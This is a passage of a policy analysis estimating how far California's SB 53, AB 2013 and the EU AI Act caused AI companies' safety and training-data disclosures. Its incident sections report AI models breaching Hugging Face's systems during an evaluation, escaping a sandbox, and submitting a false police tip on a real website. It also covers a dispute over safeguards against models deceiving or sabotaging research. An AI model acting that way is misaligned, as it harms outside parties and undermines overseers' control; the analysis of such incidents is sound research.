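The 2027 deadline for older models makes it possible to compare models from the same company. A developer must already publish a summary for a model released in September 2025, but not yet for one released in June 2025. The table counts the entries on the AI Accountability Lab's list.

| Company | Newer models with a summary | Newer models without one | Older models with a summary |
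|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Google | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| xAI | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 8 | 1 | About 12 |

The first five companies published summaries for 23 of 47 newer models, or 49%, and for none of their older ones. All five favored the models that the duty already covers, which would happen by chance 3% of the time. The 49% figure is rough because the lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary. It is probably too low for Google's models, because Google sometimes uses one document for a whole family of models.

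Habit alone doesn't explain why these five companies began publishing summaries. Companies may tend to document a model when they release it and rarely go back to old ones, whatever the law requires, but these five had not published comparable summaries when they released their older models. That tendency may explain which of the newer models they left out. All six of Anthropic's missing summaries are for models up to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all nine published ones are for later models. The duty applied equally to both groups. Anthropic seems to have prepared summaries for its current models as enforcement approached, without filling in the earlier ones.

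Microsoft is the exception because it has summaries for about a dozen models that do not need one until 2027. It may have been preparing early for that deadline, or a team that had learned to fill in the template may have used it for every model. In either case, the law affected the uncovered models too, so comparing them with the covered ones would understate the law's effect on Microsoft.

### A clear cause and an uncertain size

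For these five companies, it is much easier to show that EU law caused the training data summaries than that SB 53 caused the safety frameworks. All five already had a framework, so the effect of SB 53 depends on how many would otherwise have withdrawn it. None had published a summary before, so there is little voluntary disclosure to subtract when estimating the effect of the EU requirement. That effect would be zero only if all five had been about to start filling in the Commission's template for some other reason.

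Judging how much the documents disclose is harder. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, its entire AB 2013 disclosure, is under 300 words. OpenAI disclosed somewhat more under the EU template.

| Information | OpenAI's California statement | OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All of its systems together | GPT-5.2 |
| Amount of data | "Trillions of tokens", for all types of content combined | Over 10 trillion tokens of text and over a billion images |
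| Named datasets | None | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages |
| Name of its web crawler | No | Yes, GPTBot |
| Websites crawled | No | Only types of site, such as patent repositories |
| Companies that supplied data | No | No |
| Period of collection | Since about 2018 | About 2018 to August 2025 |

Both laws worked equally well if a coder checks only whether a document exists. Only the EU's law worked if the item is the name of at least one dataset, and neither worked if it is a list of websites. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for the main ones. Most developers mentioned Common Crawl without saying which version they used, so outsiders can't work out which pages a model learned from.

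The estimate depends more on how disclosures are scored than on whether the law caused them. Suppose a company disclosed nothing before AB 2013 and then made a general remark on each of the law's 12 topics. The law added 12 items if each remark counts as a full answer, 3 if it counts as a quarter of one, and none if only full answers count.

Some developers provided much more detail. The lab gave its highest grades to summaries from small open-model projects such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, and mostly Cs and Ds to those from the largest companies. But organizations that already favor openness would probably have published much of this detail without a law, so the law may have had the least effect on the best summaries.

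AB 2013 also does not expressly require developers to list individual works, as Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) points out. In December 2025, OpenAI urged California legislators not to require companies to tell copyright holders whether a model had trained on their works, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). Neither of OpenAI's documents in the table identifies individual works, so there is no sign that openness about general categories has extended to them.

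A fairer test would use an item that the law leaves out but that started at a similar level of disclosure. The amount of computing used to train a model is a good candidate, because Wan and colleagues found companies about as secretive about it as about their data, and rivals could use both kinds of information. If companies still don't publish it in 2026 but publish more and more training data summaries, a general turn towards openness can't explain the summaries.

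### xAI's challenge to the training data law

Three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued to block it. The company argued that training datasets are trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. It also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. A company is unlikely to sue to avoid publishing what it would have published anyway, so Y(without) was probably low at xAI.

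xAI's court challenge to the law is weaker evidence that the law forced the company to reveal much. xAI also posted a California disclosure, but according to Popular AI it names only broad groups of data. The state's lawyers argue that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. A more modest requirement is easier to defend in court but adds less information.

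A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but the company had to show that it was likely to win. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the duty still applies. If xAI wins, the duty would apply only to its competitors. Researchers could then see whether xAI takes down its statement or stops updating it, which would be rare direct evidence of a retention effect.

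### Incidents below the reporting threshold

SB 53 also covers only some incidents. Large developers must report a critical safety incident to the state only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. When companies disclose other incidents, California law does not require them to.

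On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced a breach of its systems, which it had detected and stopped on its own. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had caused the breach during an internal evaluation. OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident with a pre-release model the day before. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. But EU law may have covered it. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an article whose URL indicates that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act.

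Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on 9 October 2026. It reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Fortune described a July case in which a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site. The police had marked the tip as spam, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

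These disclosures are informative about voluntary behavior only if the company could plausibly have stayed silent. Let d be the cost to a company of disclosing an incident, e the cost of exposure after it has kept quiet, and q the probability that outsiders reveal it. A company that considers only these costs will disclose when

q × e > d

If exposure would harm the company four times as much as disclosure, the company discloses whenever q, the probability of exposure if it stays silent, is above 25%. For OpenAI, q was probably well above that after Hugging Face had announced the breach and begun to investigate. OpenAI's disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what a company does when an incident leaves no trace outside its own network.

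The Philadelphia case is better evidence, because police who had dismissed the tip as spam were unlikely to trace it to Anthropic. But by October companies were under more pressure than in an ordinary year. Euractiv reported that in August the European Commission first used its new powers to demand information about safety and cybersecurity from leading developers. Anthropic might have expected officials to ask about such cases anyway.

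### The missing denominator

The natural measure of voluntary disclosure is the share of its incidents that a company discloses. Outsiders can't calculate this share because they can count only the disclosed incidents. A company that discloses three incidents may have had only three, or it may have had 30. If it discloses six the next year, it may have become more open or had more incidents. When KQED reported on the breach, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had disclosed none, but they may still have had some. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose could therefore put the most open ones last.

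A usable substitute starts from incidents that outsiders discover independently, for example in their own security logs. The analyst then calculates the share that the company had already disclosed by the time the outsiders went public:

disclosure ratio = outsider-discovered incidents already disclosed ÷ all outsider-discovered incidents

If outsiders discover ten incidents and the company had already disclosed four of them, the ratio is 40%. If the ten were a random sample of all the company's incidents, we could also use the ratio to estimate how many it had in total. A company that had disclosed 12 incidents would have had about 12 / 0.4 = 30. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by checking how many animals in a second catch carry marks from the first.

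Outsiders mostly discover incidents that reach their own systems, though, so the sample is not random, and companies have the most reason to disclose those incidents. Suppose 10 of a company's 30 incidents affect outsiders and 20 stay inside, and the company discloses 6 of the 10 and 2 of the 20. It has disclosed 8 of 30, or 27%, but the ratio will be about 60% because it mostly reflects the incidents that affect outsiders. The ratio is therefore best treated as a likely upper limit on the share of all incidents that the company discloses.

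The ratio can also be biased in the other direction, because a company can't disclose incidents it hasn't noticed. If it notices half of its incidents and discloses 80% of those, the ratio will be 40%, even though the company is fairly open about what it knows. A disclosure law mainly affects the share of noticed incidents that a company discloses, while better monitoring would raise the share it notices. Researchers should therefore record when the company noticed an incident, when it told the people affected, and when it told the public. The two-month delay in Philadelphia includes the time taken both to detect the incident and to report it, so it could reflect poor monitoring, slow reporting or both.

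So far, the July and October disclosures provide only one clear case for the ratio, the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI did not disclose first. A result of 0 out of 1 rules out very little, since even a company that disclosed 95% of such incidents first would get it one time in 20. Hugging Face also stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, so this case may reflect OpenAI's ability to detect incidents more than its willingness to disclose them.

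### Models that companies use internally

OpenAI's statement about the breach mentioned a pre-release model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies seldom volunteer much about models at this stage, when their staff may already be using them for research. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies which facts about internal use should be public. SB 53 does require a confidential risk summary, so that summary is a covered item, while public facts about the same models are uncovered items.

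Charnock and colleagues propose 15 example disclosures that could serve as a list of items the law leaves out. They include the tasks that internal models perform, how long the models work without human direction, the share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access. Companies have published a few such facts. OpenAI said its research team used Codex, its coding tool, to monitor and debug a training run. Anthropic said its staff had widely used its Mythos model in the later stages of development and estimated that it made them four times as productive.

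These facts also help companies advertise their models. A company gains less from revealing how few changes a person checks. An analyst who just counted mentions of internal use would record growing openness even if companies published only flattering facts, so the list should separate flattering items from unflattering ones.

Because so little was public before 2026, it would be easy to see if companies began publishing more unflattering facts about their internal models, but SB 53 would be only one possible cause. A company that has already written a summary for the state can publish part of it with little extra work, but it may also disclose more because it uses internal models more. A decrease would be even harder to interpret, because only state officials could check whether a fact that disappeared from a system card had moved into the confidential summary.

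## Company documents and statements as evidence of cause

Counting disclosure items can show that a company changed what it publishes around the time of a law, but it rarely shows why. The company's own documents, and the people who wrote them, can sometimes explain the change. Political scientists draw causal conclusions from such material using process tracing, in which the analyst asks what evidence each possible explanation would have left and how surprising that evidence would be if the explanation were false. A press release praising SB 53 is weak evidence because it would be unsurprising whether or not the law caused the change. A definition copied from the statute is stronger evidence because it would be hard to explain if the law had played no part.

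### Four tests

In the 1990s, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence into four kinds of test, which differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it.

**Straw-in-the-wind evidence** makes an explanation only slightly more or less likely. If a company hired compliance lawyers in late 2025, that would fit the explanation that SB 53 led it to publish a framework, but a growing company might have hired them anyway.

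An explanation must pass a **hoop test** to remain plausible, but passing doesn't prove it. For example, SB 53's disclosure duties can have prompted a policy revision only if work on the revision began after the duties were proposed. That explanation fails the test for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he first pushed for the change in February 2025, five months before the bill contained those duties. The law could still have influenced the final text.

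**Smoking-gun evidence** would be very surprising if the explanation were false, though its absence proves little. OpenAI's compliance framework covers, among other harms, a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses the same two figures to define catastrophic risk, and OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen both by coincidence.

A **doubly decisive test** settles the question whatever the result. Suppose a court released a company's complete planning records for its framework. The records would almost certainly show a decision to publish because of the law if the law was the reason for the framework, and almost certainly would not otherwise. Outsiders rarely have such complete records.

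Bayes' rule puts numbers on these tests:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the explanation is false. For example, OpenAI's California training data statement names the statute in its title. Suppose 90% of documents written because of a law would name it in their titles, and 10% of other documents would. The ratio is then 9. An analyst who started with odds of 1 to 1 that the document exists because of the law would now have odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%.

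The table applies the same rule to each test, starting from 50% and using invented probabilities.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the law was the cause | Chance if it was not | Probability after finding it | Probability after finding it absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 99% | 50% | 66% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | 40% | 2% | 95% | 38% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

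These inputs are judgments, so the analyst should publish them and test other values. For example, companies sometimes present existing work as compliance. If 30% of documents with other causes would also name the statute, the ratio in the first example drops from 9 to 3 and the probability to 75%. The analyst should avoid counting the same evidence twice. A press release about the training data statement would probably name the statute regardless of why the company published the statement, so multiplying by 9 again would raise the probability to almost 99% without any new information.

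The 90% is also only the probability that the law caused the company to publish the document, and some of the contents might have been public anyway. Suppose a new framework contains 20 items, and 15 of them were already in a voluntary policy that would have stayed online without the law. If the law caused the framework, it added at most 5 public items. With a 90% probability that it did, the expected addition is at most 4.5 items.

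### What is new in Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic's transparency page (2026) summarizes which risks the company's voluntary policy and compliance framework each cover. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how the voluntary policy changed in February 2026. With both sources, readers can compare the compliance framework with the voluntary policy before and after that revision.

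| Risk | Voluntary policy before February 2026 | Compliance framework | Voluntary policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks | Under assessment, not a formal category | Yes | No |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Not a formal category | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes, by July 2026 | No |
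| Automated AI research | Yes | Not in Anthropic's summary | Yes |

The right baseline for the compliance framework is the older version of Anthropic's voluntary policy. Measured against that version, harmful manipulation is new, and cyberattacks and sabotage have become formal categories. Comparing only the current documents could overstate the law's effect. Three risks in the framework are missing from the current voluntary policy, but the policy covered nuclear weapons until two months after the framework came out, and Anthropic was already assessing cyberattacks.

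The EU rules explain why Anthropic added harmful manipulation better than California's law, which is probably not the reason. The EU Code lists harmful manipulation as a risk, and Anthropic did not mention it when announcing the framework in December 2025.

It's unclear why Anthropic dropped nuclear weapons from its voluntary policy. Williams and Freund note that the company gave no reason, and suggest that it may have come to think a catastrophe involving these weapons was unlikely. Anthropic might also have felt free to drop the topic because another document now covered it. In that case, the law would have moved the disclosure to that document without increasing what Anthropic disclosed.

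Laws can also influence voluntary policies. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses the definitions in laws such as SB 53 elsewhere. The footnote would not exist without such laws, but it contains no information about the risks of Anthropic's models.

The Risk Reports that Anthropic began publishing under the same policy are more important. They assess the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and Anthropic promises one every three to six months. Williams and Freund observe that the reports are broadly consistent in content with the confidential summaries that SB 53 requires every quarter. Perhaps Anthropic had to write those summaries anyway and found it easy to publish something similar.

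Karnofsky's account suggests that Anthropic began this kind of reporting voluntarily. He describes an earlier report, from 2025, in which Anthropic explained to its board and the public why it believed its new safeguards met its own standard. Staff found that writing it exposed weaknesses, and that having to explain later changes discouraged them from increasing risks. Anthropic therefore had reasons to publish such reports before SB 53 contained any disclosure duties, although the law may have influenced how often it does so.

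### Where the text of OpenAI's framework comes from

OpenAI also has two documents: the voluntary Preparedness Framework, and the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for California and EU laws. When OpenAI (2026) announced the second, it explained that the document "applies relevant parts" of the voluntary approach to specific legal obligations. Individual passages show which parts already existed and which came from the laws.

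| Passage in the compliance framework | Where else it appears | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the middle tier of cyber capability | Almost word for word in OpenAI's voluntary definition of "High" capability | Older voluntary text |
| Harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion | SB 53 | California |
| Material changes published with reasons within 30 days | SB 53 | California |
| Headings on risk identification, analysis and acceptance | A METR template based mainly on the EU Code | EU |
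| Harmful manipulation as a risk category | EU Code | EU |

The last row is the clearest sign that a law changed which risks OpenAI covers. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced in April 2025 that the company would handle persuasion outside its voluntary framework. Thirteen months later, a closely related risk appeared in the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators. Without the EU rules, the company would have had little reason to include it.

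OpenAI disclosed little about harmful manipulation beyond naming it as a category. The company describes its approach to this risk as "exploratory" and gives no tiers for it, although it gives three for each of the other risks.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute over SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated a model as having High cyber capability for the first time. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

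*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework. The group argued that a High rating required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the model in question had not shown that ability. It said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

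OpenAI had already called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" in a note in the system card and promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

OpenAI and the Midas Project also disagreed about the evidence. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's interpretation of the rule matters because, if the rule applied, the company had probably not met it. OpenAI wrote that its monitoring of internal use, which checks activity only afterwards, would not be adequate for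 a formal report on safeguards against these risks. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The note is weak evidence that SB 53 caused OpenAI to publish it. Legal risk is a plausible motive, but OpenAI may instead have expected watchdog groups to notice, or wanted to correct an honest mistake. The note does not mention the law, and any of these motives could have produced much the same text.

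The dispute also shows how disclosure can hurt the company that discloses. Critics could make their case because OpenAI had published its framework, its reasons for the High rating and the weaknesses of its monitoring. Another company might conclude that it's safer to publish less.

### How legal force affects the wording

Companies could respond to this risk by writing more precise commitments, vaguer ones or fewer of them. OpenAI's note made its rule more precise but less demanding, because the safeguards would apply to fewer models. Researchers should therefore code how clear a commitment is separately from how much it requires.

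OpenAI's compliance framework, published almost four months later, does not contain the disputed rule. It covers internally used models only "in some cases". OpenAI names this document as its framework under SB 53, so it could now argue that breaking the Preparedness Framework would not break the law, though SB 53's ban on misleading statements would still apply. Anthropic had separated its legal and voluntary documents before the dispute, so the dispute cannot be the only reason companies do this. Separate documents let a company publish more ambitious promises without making them all legally enforceable.

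There is less evidence that legal force makes the wording vaguer. OpenAI's compliance framework gives exact deadlines for publishing changes and reviewing the document, and these match the rules it was written for. The framework is much less definite about outside experts, from whom OpenAI "may solicit" advice, but this shows a change only if the older document was firmer on the same point. The definition of High cyber capability is nearly identical in both documents, apart from an added phrase about helping small organizations. xAI's removal of its numerical limits fits the idea better, but it is only one case.

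The next version of the Preparedness Framework could provide better evidence of cause. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing one, after its models broke into another company's systems. If the incident mainly prompted the revision, the largest changes would likely be to testing, containment and monitoring. If legal risk mainly prompted it, OpenAI would likely also soften promises that outsiders can easily check, including ones unrelated to the incident.

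### Weighing statements by interest

A company that says it already did everything a law requires may be telling the truth, claiming credit or arguing that the law is unnecessary. Suppose it would say so 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the statement raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to only 60%. Archived documents are a much better test of the claim.

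Anthropic said SB 53 kept companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". The law did not stop Anthropic from backing away from its own pledge to pause development, but the company did so openly, which fits the claim. This is weak support because Anthropic had published and explained changes to its policy before the law.

OpenAI's position has changed more. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and warned California's governor in a letter that small companies often could not absorb the costs of regulation. On 2 June 2026, it proposed a federal framework for governing the most capable models, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). In August, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as the first such request from a major AI lab.

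The July break-in probably explains what OpenAI asked for in August, but it cannot explain why the company supported federal regulation in June. In August, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past other organizations' security and reach confidential information. It also wanted stronger security throughout development.

These requests don't show that OpenAI would disclose more without a law, because they concern monitoring and security more than publication. OpenAI also already had such measures in place, and said they had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. He argued that the proposed rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors if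 they eventually applied to more companies, but added that they might be needed anyway. The requests could be sincere and still serve OpenAI's interests.

OpenAI's opposition to the bill as a whole, like the business groups', is weak evidence about disclosure. Statements that hurt the company making them deserve more weight. OpenAI had little reason to call its own monitoring inadequate unless it believed it, but that admission is evidence about its safeguards, not about why it published the system card.

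### Internal records and interviews

The table ranks sources from most to least useful as evidence of a company's motives, although a detailed filing can be more useful than a former employee's vague memory.

| Source | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and internal emails released in litigation | Staff wrote them while making the decision | Each side selects what helps its case, and legal advice usually stays confidential |
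| Former staff | They know which options the company rejected | They may misremember, hold a grudge or be bound by confidentiality agreements |
| Regulatory filings | False statements can bring penalties | They describe compliance, rarely motives, and many are confidential |
| Press statements | They are public and dated | Companies write them to persuade |

Karnofsky's post falls between the second and last rows. He worked at Anthropic and led the revision he was defending, but he wrote in a personal capacity and admitted that the company had given a misleading impression of how binding its earlier promises were. The dates he gives are more useful than his opinion of the result, because colleagues' accounts and old drafts could show them to be wrong.

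Litigation could eventually provide better evidence. For example, if xAI's challenge to California's training data law goes to trial, the court might release records of what the company had planned to publish before the law. Even an early draft may include material that the company would have cut for reasons unrelated to any law.

Interviewers should start by asking who first proposed the document, when, and whether a draft existed before July 2025, when SB 53 gained its disclosure duties. If they start by asking whether a law caused the disclosure, current staff will probably repeat the company's public position. They should then ask what the lawyers added or removed, which results the safety team wanted to publish but could not, and whether anyone proposed dropping an item that the law now requires. The last question is one of the few ways to find evidence of a retention effect, since a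 withdrawal that the law prevented leaves no public trace.

Researchers can ask whether a company canceled or postponed any disclosure work after the governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. If it did, the company had been doing that work because the bill might become law. If the work continued unchanged, other motives were probably enough, although the company may have expected another bill soon. This question is more informative than asking what the company would have done if the governor had vetoed SB 53, because it asks about something that happened and doesn't invite people to guess.

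Interviewers should question safety, policy and legal staff separately, because each group sees a different part of the decision. When an answer depends on timing, they should ask for a dated document. They should also ask about an item that no law requires companies to disclose, such as the amount of computing used to train a model. If staff also credit SB 53 with changes in the disclosure of that item, they may be attributing everything that happened after the law to the law itself.

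## Combining the evidence into an estimate

Dates, comparison groups and company documents each help estimate part of Y(without). To combine them, the analyst has to choose numbers, some of them by judgment. The example below estimates the effect of SB 53 on three disclosure items at seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. This is a plausible list of the companies SB 53 covers, since Brookings put their number at about five to eight. Numbers labeled "assumed" illustrate the calculation and are not findings.

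The three items are a published safety framework, a training data summary and a confidential report of a critical safety incident. SB 53 requires the framework and the incident report, while AB 2013 and the EU AI Act require the training data summary. The example includes the summary because companies disclosed very little about their data before those laws, and because a careless analyst would credit SB 53 with every disclosure that appeared in 2026.

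### Bounds that assume nothing

The economist Charles Manski developed a method that starts with what the data can establish without any assumptions. Suppose 6 of 7 covered companies, or 86%, publish an item under the law. Without the law, anywhere from none to all of them might have published it. The law's effect therefore lies between −14 percentage points, if all seven would have published, and +86 points, if none would have. This range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so the analyst needs assumptions to narrow it.

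| Assumption | Companies publishing without the law | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 7 | −14 to +86 |
| The law never makes a company stop publishing | 0 to 6 | 0 to +86 |
| The same, and the 5 companies that published before the law would have continued | 5 or 6 | 0 to +14 |

It is reasonable to assume that the law never reduces disclosure of a document it requires. The assumption is riskier for the detail inside the document, because legal liability can make companies vaguer.

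Assuming that five companies would have continued narrows the range much more, from 86 points to 14. But it also rules out any retention effect at those companies. Someone who thinks the law is valuable mainly because it prevents withdrawals can't accept this assumption.

The actual record on frameworks makes this assumption even more important. By December 2025, METR listed all seven companies as having published a framework. If all seven still publish one, then without any assumptions the law's effect could be anywhere from 0 to +100 points, and assuming that the law never reduces disclosure doesn't narrow that range. Assuming that all seven would have continued without the law gives an effect of exactly zero, but that precision comes entirely from the assumption.

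### A probability for each company and item

An analyst who is unsure whether a company would have continued can give a probability instead. Let Y be 1 if the company discloses the item with the law and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability that it would have disclosed the item without the law. Then:

expected number of additional disclosers = sum of (Y − p) over all companies

The table applies this to safety frameworks on 1 January 2026. It compares the actual world with one where no law anywhere requires disclosure but legislators might still pass one.

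| Company | Y | p (assumed) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Google | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Amazon | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Meta | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Total | 7 | 6.48 | 0.52 |

The expected effect is 0.52 of a company, or about 7 percentage points. The probabilities are high because all seven companies published before SB 53 took effect, and because CSIS found that the state bills that became law mirror industry practice. They are highest for the three companies that had frameworks by May 2024. xAI's is lowest because its first draft was mostly placeholders, and it replaced that draft only when the EU's duties were starting and SB 53 was pending.

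The average doesn't show how uncertain the result is. If the companies would have decided independently, there is a 57% chance that all seven would have published anyway, in which case the law had no effect on that date. If they would all have made the same choice, there is a 93% chance of no effect and a 7% chance of an effect of 100 points. The average is the same in both cases. Because companies copy each other, the truth is probably between these two cases.

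The probabilities also have to differ by item. In Wang and colleagues' study of White House pledges, companies averaged 53% overall but only 17% on protecting model weights, so using the overall average for every item would make some estimates badly wrong.

The starting probabilities are low for training data summaries. All seven companies had posted at least one EU summary by late 2026, but five had published nothing comparable before. Suppose p is 0.05 for each of those five, 0.10 for Amazon and 0.15 for Microsoft, which has documented older models that do not need a summary yet. These assumed values add up to 0.5, so the expected effect is 6.5 of the seven companies, or 93 percentage points.

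AB 2013 and the EU rules together account for that effect, and SB 53 contributes nothing to it. The combined effect would be zero for a list of crawled websites, which no developer had provided by August. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* found that Anthropic's California document was the most detailed of the three it examined and was an attempt to cover everything the law specifies, while OpenAI's and Google's were vague.

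Confidential incident reports have no voluntary equivalent, because California had no channel for them before SB 53. Every report that a company files there is therefore additional. But a company might have told some other authority about the incident, so it is more useful to estimate how many incidents officials would not otherwise have learned about:

additional incidents known to officials = N × (c − v)

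The number of incidents reported because of the law is N × (c − v), where N is the number of incidents that meet the legal definition, c is the share that companies report under the law, and v is the share they would have reported to some authority without it. With assumed values of N = 2, c = 90% and v = 20%, the effect is 1.4 incidents. If the EU's reporting duty would still apply without SB 53, v might be 50%, which would reduce the effect to 0.8 incidents.

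N could also be zero, and then the effect is zero however well companies comply. The Hugging Face breach, the best-known incident of 2026, did not meet the threshold, according to Pho. But the law also covers some incidents that injure no one and that outsiders might never hear about. In the text reproduced by AGORA, one example is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

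Seven companies on the default quarterly schedule would each year send California 28 summaries of risks from internal use. The law lets each company set a different reasonable schedule, so the actual number may be lower.

### How the effect grows over time

SB 53 may have added few frameworks by January 2026 and still have a large effect later. Suppose every covered company would publish an item voluntarily today, but each year 10% of those still publishing would stop. After three years, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% would remain. If the law prevents all of these withdrawals, its effect grows from zero to 27 points. In general, for an annual withdrawal rate w and t years:

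retention effect = 1 − (1 − w)^t

| Assumed annual withdrawal rate | Effect after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 points | 6 points | 10 points |
| 5% | 5 points | 14 points | 23 points |
| 10% | 10 points | 27 points | 41 points |
| 25% | 25 points | 58 points | 76 points |

Rates from the record of voluntary disclosure fall on either side of this range, at about 1.6% a year for METR's framework elements and the equivalent of about 32% a year for pledges to pause development.

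With seven companies, even a substantial withdrawal rate can go unnoticed for years. If the companies decide independently and each has a 10% chance of withdrawing each year, there is an 11% chance that none will have withdrawn after three years. At 2% a year, the chance is 65%. Even at the 10% rate, an evaluation of SB 53's first year would have to detect an effect of less than one company.

The formula assumes that a company never resumes a disclosure it has dropped. If 20% of the companies that had stopped publishing resumed each year, 78% would be publishing after three years instead of 73%, and the law's estimated effect would be 22 percentage points. The formula also assumes that the law prevents every withdrawal, which is more plausible when a company would have withdrawn a whole framework than when it would have removed one paragraph.

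### Updating without counting a fact twice

The analyst should update the starting probabilities using evidence about timing, comparison groups and documents. Multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence works only if each ratio accounts for the evidence already used.

In a hypothetical example, a company publishes its first summary of risk tests ten days before a legal deadline. The analyst initially assigns a 50% probability that the company would not have published it without the law. All the ratios below are assumed.

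| Evidence | Ratio considered alone | Ratio given the evidence above it |
|---|---|---|
| The company published ten days before the deadline | 4 | 4 |
| Similar companies outside the law published nothing | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The document names the law | 3 | 1.2 |
| Combined ratio | 18 | 7.2 |
| Probability that the law was necessary | 95% | 88% |

The ratio for naming the law falls because the date has already provided most of the same information. Perhaps 90% of documents that a law caused would name it, but so would 75% of other documents published just before the deadline, since companies like to present them as compliance. The ratio is therefore 90/75, or 1.2. After this update, p for the company is 12% instead of 50%, so it contributes 0.88 of a company to the total effect instead of 0.50.

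Different sources can also report the same fact. METR and the Future of Life Institute both record that Anthropic has a framework, but they are describing the same documents. The institute observed that five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. This overlaps with the December 2025 publication dates, so an analyst who has already used those dates should give it little extra weight. To guard against double counting, an analyst can list the underlying events, such as "xAI published a framework on 30 December 2025", and record every source and argument that relies on each one.

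The evidence also has to concern the specific disclosure being estimated. The date of xAI's December framework strongly suggests that SB 53 prompted that version. But xAI already had a framework from August, so the date is almost no evidence that the company would otherwise have had none, and it does not justify lowering xAI's 0.80 in the table above.

Results from other industries should not enter as another ratio. They are better used to check the final number.

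### Asking forecasters about a world without the law

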